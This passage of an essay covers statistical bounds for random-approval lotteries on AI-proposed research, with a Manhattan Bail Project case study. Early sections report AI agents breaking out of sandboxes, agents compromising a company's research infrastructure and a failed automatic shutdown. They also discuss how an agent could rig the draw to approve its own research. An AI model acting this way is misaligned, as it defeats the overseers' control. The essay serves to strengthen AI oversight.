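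These figures assume that the company notices every incident. If it noticed only half, 60 apparently clean runs would be compatible with a rate near 10%. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth break-in, which happened in January, and the company found it only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

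Such reviews cover far more runs than any lottery and are probably the better way to find weaknesses in a sandbox. The incidents in the first review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A company shouldn't use this as its lottery's incident rate. The six runs were cyberattack exercises, one random approval may involve hundreds of separate agent sessions, and the logs also have selective labels, because they contain only tasks that someone chose to run.

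### Overruling a human "no"

One objection to randomized approval is that running proposals people have rejected may weaken their authority over the AI system, however hazardous or safe the proposals are. Agents could learn that a rejected proposal still has a one-in-ten chance of being run, and might ask for more as a result. Overseers might take less care if they thought the lottery would correct their mistakes. If a rejected experiment did cause harm, the company would find it hard to explain why it had ignored the people who rejected it.

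Random approval leaves humans in charge of the whole procedure. They decide whether to hold a lottery, set the exploration rate and remove hazardous proposals, and they can stop any run. The AI system has no say in the draw. People who use a lottery to test their own judgement keep their authority, just as a bank that makes a few random loans doesn't hand its lending decisions to the applicants.

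This reply is convincing only if the company distinguishes between "this probably won't work" and "you must not do this". The lottery can override the first verdict, because the overseers agreed in advance that it might be wrong, but must never override the second. Using different words for the two verdicts in the approval system would make this clear to staff and agents. The reply also works better for the company than for an individual overseer, who may have had no part in setting up the lottery. Any overseer should therefore be able to halt a random run for safety reasons without first convincing a manager.

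OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't work on September 20. A company that relies on the reply that people can stop any run should therefore test its stop mechanism regularly on real jobs and have a person on duty who can cut off a run by hand. If the mechanism fails a test, the company should pause the random runs until it works.

The draw also needs protection. Agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, so a company can't assume its internal systems are out of an agent's reach. If an agent could change the list of eligible proposals, the random numbers or the approval records, it could approve its own research. The company should keep all three on a separate system that its research agents can't access.

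## How exclusions bias the track record

In the example with 1,000 proposals, the 100 hazardous ones are rightly kept out of the draw. But the AI system did make them, so any figure for all its proposals has to account for them. Weighting can't do this, because it divides each result by the proposal's approval probability, and the hazardous proposals have no results and an approval probability of zero.

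### Overlap

The missing condition is overlap, which requires every case in the population of interest to have some chance of being run. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies what happens without overlap in systems such as film recommenders, which learn from logs of what they showed people earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The policy that produced the logs has full support for a new policy if it had some chance of taking every action the new one might take in the same situation.

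Overlap therefore depends on the question as well as the data. The example has enough overlap to estimate what would happen if the company ran every non-hazardous proposal, and the answer is about 23.3%. There is no overlap for estimating what would happen if the company ran the hazardous proposals too.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that a weighted estimate that ignores the gap is off, on average, by exactly the reward that the missing cases would have earned. In effect, the formula scores each missing case as zero, which can make the estimate too low or too high depending on the scale. If the company scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the 210 estimated successes give a rate of 21%, as if all 100 hazardous proposals would fail. If it scores a failure as −1 and a success as 0, the 690 estimated failures give an average of −0.69, or a success rate of 31%, as if all 100 would succeed.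 In one of their experiments, a system trained with plain weighting did much worse when the rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1.

Dividing by 900 and presenting 23.3% as the success rate for all 1,000 proposals doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that hazardous proposals succeed as often as the others.

### Worst-case bounds

The 21% and 31% are also the lowest and highest rates compatible with the estimates. The economist Charles Manski proposed bounds of this kind in 1990, and Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, build on them. They split the quantity of interest into a part that the data can determine and a part that they can't, then fill in the second part with the lowest and highest possible outcomes. If A is the number of approved successes, T the weighted estimate for the eligible pool, E the number of excluded proposals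 and N the number of all proposals, the success rate lies between

(A + T)/N and (A + T + E)/N.

The table compares the example with a version in which the company excludes 300 proposals and the remaining 400 still succeed 15% of the time.

| | 100 excluded | 300 excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated successes in the eligible pool | 90 of 600 | 60 of 400 |
| Success rate over all 1,000 proposals | 21% to 31% | 18% to 48% |
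| Success rate over the 700 rejected | 13% to 27% | 9% to 51% |
| Share of workable ideas that overseers approved | 39% to 57% | 25% to 67% |

The interval for all proposals is always as wide as the excluded share, so it spans ten points in one case and 30 in the other. More draws don't narrow it. If the company ran all 600 eligible proposals, it would eliminate the sampling error and still have a ten-point gap. With only 60 draws, it has both problems. The standard error is about 2.6 points, and allowing 1.645 standard errors at each end gives a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 35%. (The usual multiplier is 1.96, but the truth can't be near both ends at once.)

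Even wide bounds can show whether overseers pick better proposals than they reject. The overseers' picks succeeded 40% of the time. With 100 exclusions, the rejected proposals would succeed less often than that even if every hazardous one succeeded. Ignoring sampling error, this holds for up to about 205 exclusions. With 300, the company can no longer tell whether the overseers' picks were better.

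### Three remedies and their prices

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn from data without full support. They tested the methods on image-classification and credit-card data from which they had deliberately removed support for some actions.

One remedy is to bar the new policy from any action that the old one had no chance of taking. This eliminates the bias, but the new policy can't choose the best action if the logs never covered it, even if similar actions worked in similar situations. The system also has to look up the old policy's probabilities for every new case, and after several rounds of updates it has to consult a series of old policies. This remedy performed poorly in the tests. For an AI company, it would mean that a more autonomous system still couldn't run excluded kinds of work. The company would lose any good ideas in that work, and someone would have to keep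 applying the exclusion criteria to every new proposal.

Another option is to extrapolate the reward, which means filling in a guess for each missing outcome. A cautious guess is the lowest possible reward, and a more ambitious one is a model's prediction. The remaining bias equals the average error of the guesses multiplied by the share of cases they cover. If forecasts for the 100 hazardous proposals were 20 points too high on average, the overall rate would be two points too high. An error of that size may be tolerable, but nobody would know how large it was. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave their prediction model less information about each case, the methods that relied on it performed substantially worse, and those methods have no safeguard against poor predictions.

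The remaining option is to restrict the policy. The company considers only policies that would take unsupported actions at most a small fraction of the time, which Sachdeva and colleagues call κ. If κ is 5%, missing outcomes can shift a success rate by at most five percentage points. But some bias remains, someone has to choose κ, and the company can't consider a policy that relies heavily on unsupported actions, however good it is. Sachdeva and colleagues prefer this remedy because it did well in their tests without needing a prediction model.

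The preference for restricting the policy rather than the actions doesn't carry over to hazardous research. It assumes that unsupported actions mostly have low rewards, so taking a few does limited damage. But an AI system that kept 98% of its runs to tested kinds of work could still cause a disaster with the other 2%. For hazardous proposals, the company should restrict the actions, even though that remedy did badly in the tests. Restricting the policy makes more sense for proposals the company excluded because they were expensive.

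Sachdeva and colleagues also prove that the sum of the weights of the cases that ran, divided by the number of all cases, falls short of 1 on average by exactly the share that had no chance of running. This result can be used to audit a lottery. In the example, 300 approved proposals count once and 60 drawn ones count ten times, which adds up to 900, and the missing 100 are the hazardous proposals. If each eligible proposal instead had its own one-in-ten draw and only 35 of them ran, the weights would add up to 650, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce. That would be a reason to check whether staff were quietly dropping proposals that the records listed as eligible.

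### Changing the question

Economists often respond to poor overlap by trimming, or dropping the cases that the data cover badly. *Moving the Goalposts*, by Crump, Hotz and colleagues, works out which cases to drop when comparing people who received some treatment with people who didn't. Dropping everyone whose estimated chance of treatment was below 10% or above 90% is often close to the best choice.

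The estimate then covers only the people who remain, which changes the question being answered, as the title indicates. A company would also need to adapt the rule before using it for a track record. Approved proposals have a 100% chance of being run, so the rule taken literally would drop all of them, although their outcomes are the best-known part of the record. At the lower end, the rule would drop every large proposal from the cost-aware lottery that gave small proposals a 25% chance of being drawn and large ones a 2.5% chance. The company would get a more stable figure for small proposals, which it could reasonably report as long as it didn't call it the AI system's success rate.

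### Narrower bounds from assumptions

Worst-case bounds allow for all 100 hazardous proposals succeeding, which is hard to believe if similar proposals succeed 15% of the time. Khan and colleagues use such similarities by assuming a limit on how fast the average outcome changes as cases become less alike. If two cases are a distance d apart, their expected outcomes may differ by at most L × d, where the analyst chooses L.

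Suppose a company rates the distance between proposals from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Each excluded proposal is 0.2 away from a group that succeeds 15% of the time, and no closer group is available for comparison. If L is 0.5, the excluded proposals' success rate can differ from that group's by at most 0.5 × 0.2, or ten percentage points.

| L | Success rate of the 100 excluded | Success rate over all 1,000 |
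|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% to 25% | 21.5% to 23.5% |
| 1 | 0% to 35% | 21% to 24.5% |
| 2 | 0% to 55% | 21% to 26.5% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 21% to 31% |

The table shows how much of a narrow interval comes from the assumption. Data can reveal that L is too small if similar cases that did run had very different outcomes, but this may take a lot of data. In simulations by Khan and colleagues with a standard data set on yeast, an L of 2 passed this check in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 cases and in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. A company with 360 completed runs could easily rely on an L that is far too small. No amount of data from eligible proposals can show that the same L holds for hazardous ones. A small change in what an experiment tries to do may make it both dangerous and effective.

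A company can instead assume that success never becomes less likely as the overseers' score rises. An excluded proposal that scores between two tested groups must then have a success rate between theirs. This approach doesn't require measuring distances, but it does require the overseers' scores to be right.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach and studies companies that follow a fixed rule with no randomness. Customers just above and just below the rule's cut-off are nearly alike, so comparing them shows what the decision changed. Applied to the online marketplace Mercari, the method predicted that sending a coupon to more customers would bring in more than it cost. Extending the result to customers far from the cut-off requires assuming that the difference in outcome between any two actions is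 the same for everyone.

A company may likewise learn something about proposals that were barely too hazardous for the draw from those that were barely safe enough. That could help reviewers who are considering moving the safety cutoff slightly. The company would learn little this way about a proposal that every reviewer would exclude.

### Which way the bias runs

Danger and value may well go together in AI research, since a reviewer may exclude a dual-use proposal precisely because it looks likely to work. Suppose 60% of the 100 hazardous proposals would succeed. The AI system's true success rate would then be 27%, compared with 23.3% for the non-hazardous proposals, so the company would underestimate what its system can do. It would also overestimate the overseers, who approved 44% of the workable ideas and not 57%. (They were right not to approve the hazardous ones, of course, so this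 isn't a criticism of their decisions.)

The record can also make the AI system look safer than it is. If reviewers removed the most dangerous proposals before the draw, the remaining runs will have a lower incident rate than the company should expect if the system ran whatever it proposed. A company that looked only at its lottery could therefore underestimate both the system's capability and its danger.

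When overseers call ideas hazardous because they dislike them, the direction of the bias depends on which ideas they exclude. Suppose they wrongly exclude 60 more proposals, 30 of which would have succeeded. The success rate in the eligible pool falls from 15% to 11%, and the overseers appear to have approved 67% of the workable ideas. If none of the 60 would have succeeded, the rate rises to nearly 17%, and the AI system looks better than it should.

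| | Correct exclusions | 60 more, half of them workable | 60 more, all hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the eligible pool | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Success rate over all non-excluded proposals | 23% | 21% | 25% |
| Bounds over all 1,000 proposals | 21% to 31% | 18% to 34% | 21% to 37% |

The bounds remain correct in every column, whatever the overseers' motives. They get wider, which at least shows that the company knows less.

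### Cost caps

A cap on the cost of random runs leaves the same kind of gap. Suppose 100 of the 600 eligible proposals exceed the cap, so the company never draws them. Together with the hazardous ones, 200 proposals now have no chance of being run. If the other 500 succeed 15% of the time, the overall rate is somewhere between 19.5% and 39.5%, depending on how many of those 200 would succeed.

The gap is more serious if the company cares about the value of successes and not only their number. Suppose a large success is worth ten small ones. The 100 large proposals could then be worth as much as 1,000 small successes, about five times the estimated 195 successes among everything else. If the company can't put an upper limit on the value of a breakthrough, it has no worst-case bound on the value of what it excluded.

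The direction of this bias is hard to guess. Some ideas work only at scale, so a cap could make the AI system look worse than it is. But large projects also have more ways to fail, so excluding them could make it look better. Deadlines can have a similar effect. If the company counts only results that arrive within a quarter, slow projects drop out of the record even though nobody decided to exclude them.

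But the company can close a gap caused by cost by spending money. Giving large proposals a small chance of being run restores overlap, though it makes the estimate less stable. The company should therefore assign a probability of zero only to hazardous proposals.

### The Manhattan Bail Project

A bail experiment in New York also excluded many defendants. In October 1961, the Vera Foundation began testing whether judges could release more defendants before trial without asking for bail. Law students interviewed people shortly after their arrest, gave them points for steady jobs, homes and family ties, and deducted points for past convictions. They checked the answers, usually by telephone, and recommended release for people with enough points. They did not interview anyone charged with homicide, most drug offences or certain sex crimes, and at first they excluded other serious charges too.

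For the experiment, the project withheld its recommendation for half of the defendants it considered good risks. Criminologists usually describe this split as random. During the first year, judges released about 60% of the defendants whom the project recommended and about 15% of the others.

By April 1964, the project had these results:

| Stage | Defendants |
|---|---|
| All defendants | 13,000 |
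| Excluded because of the charge | 3,000 |
| Interviewed | 10,000 |
| Recommended for release | 4,000 |
| Released by a judge | 2,195 |
| Failed to return to court | 15 |

The experiment randomized the recommendation, while judges still decided whom to release. It is therefore good evidence that recommendations changed judges' decisions, and it supports the claim that judges had been jailing many people who would have come back. With a recommendation, judges released 60 of every 100 good risks, about 45 more than without one. If about 1% of those 60 didn't return, that is 0.6 people. Even if all of those were among the extra 45, only 1.3% of the extra people failed to return. This assumes that the later no-show rate also held in the first year, and that a recommendation never led a judge to keep someone in jail.

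However, the project did not count as failures roughly another 1.5% of released defendants who missed a court date but came back later, on their own or after the staff found them. The project also sent reminders, so its results apply to release with reminders. Of the released defendants, 60% were acquitted or had their cases dropped, compared with 23% of the control group. But judges had picked whom to release, so the released defendants may have had weaker cases against them.

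The project's results could not show how defendants in general would behave. Based on its releases alone, the share of all 13,000 defendants who would have returned could have been anywhere from 17% to almost 100%. The excluded charges account for 23 percentage points of that range, and defendants whom the project didn't recommend or judges didn't release account for the rest.

Later accounts tend to omit these limits. Vera Institute of Justice's *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial Process* (2003) credits the project with reforms that led to the federal Bail Reform Act of 1966, but its summary doesn't mention the excluded charges. It adds that people released on a promise had "twice the appearance rate of those released on bail". The project had selected people it considered good risks, so some of that difference would have existed anyway.

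Evidence about serious charges had to come from elsewhere, such as a similar project in Washington, D.C., that excluded no offences. In its first three and a half months, judges released 54 people on their own recognizance, and none failed to appear. Several people released through the project faced homicide or murder charges. This was encouraging but far too little evidence to settle the matter, because even for the whole group, no failures among 54 people is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

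### How the excluded set grows

The Manhattan project reduced its exclusions as it gained experience, but its successor added an exclusion under pressure. In 1977, the city and Vera created the Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) to continue the project's work. That summer, during the outcry over the "Son of Sam" murders, protesters called for the agency's closure. According to CJA, the deputy mayor who chaired its board announced that the agency would stop making recommendations in homicide cases.

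An AI company will face similar pressure after every incident. Adding an exclusion is quick and often right, while removing one requires evidence that the company can't collect while the exclusion is in place. If a company starts with 100 exclusions per 1,000 proposals and adds 25 each quarter, it will have 300 after two years, and its interval will have widened from 10 points to 30.

A growing list of exclusions also makes quarters hard to compare. The success rate in the eligible pool may rise because the AI system has improved or because reviewers have started excluding a kind of work that usually fails. To tell these apart, the company can trim its old records by dropping the proposals that today's criteria would exclude, then recalculate the earlier rates with the correct weights. The rates then cover the same kinds of work in every quarter. Each criterion should also have a review date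 so that a temporary reaction to an incident doesn't become permanent by default.

### What to report

The company should settle its exclusion criteria before anyone sees the overseers' verdicts. Ideally, the safety reviewers would assess all 1,000 proposals without knowing which ones the overseers rejected, so that they couldn't use an exclusion to protect a colleague's judgement. They would also identify any proposals of a hazardous kind that the overseers approved and the company ran under close supervision. The results of those proposals are some evidence about hazardous work, although the overseers picked the cases.

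The excluded share belongs next to every success rate, with separate counts for hazard and cost. The company should report the rate for the eligible pool separately from the bounds for all proposals, since one is an estimate from a random sample and the other mostly reflects missing data. For the example, a report could look like this:

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Approved proposals that succeeded | 120 of 300 (40%) |
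| Success rate in the eligible pool | 15% (95% interval 6% to 24%) |
| Excluded as hazardous | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Excluded because of cost | 0 |
| Success rate over all proposals, worst-case bounds | 21% to 31% |
| The same bounds with sampling error | 17% to 35% |

Adding a forecast or a smoothness assumption can narrow the range, but anyone who does so should state it beside the result and show how the range changes without it.

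A second panel should review a random sample of the exclusions without running any of the proposals. Mixing in some eligible proposals and hiding the original decisions would let the panel catch missed hazards as well as needless exclusions. If the panel reads 30 of the 100 excluded proposals and would have allowed six, then about 20 of the 100 exclusions are doubtful, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 32. The company shouldn't put those six straight into the draw, because one reviewer saw a danger in them. It could use the disagreements to clarify the criteria for the next quarter.

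No result from this record justifies letting the AI system do excluded kinds of work without approval. If the system succeeds in 40% of its approved proposals and does surprisingly well in the lottery, the company may have grounds to give it more freedom in the kinds of research tested. But the company has no random runs of cyberattack research or changes to live monitoring, so even a perfect score elsewhere would leave the worst-case bounds on the success rate for that work at 0% and 100%. To widen the system's autonomy there, the company needs separate evidence, starting with supervised work that people approve one case at a time.
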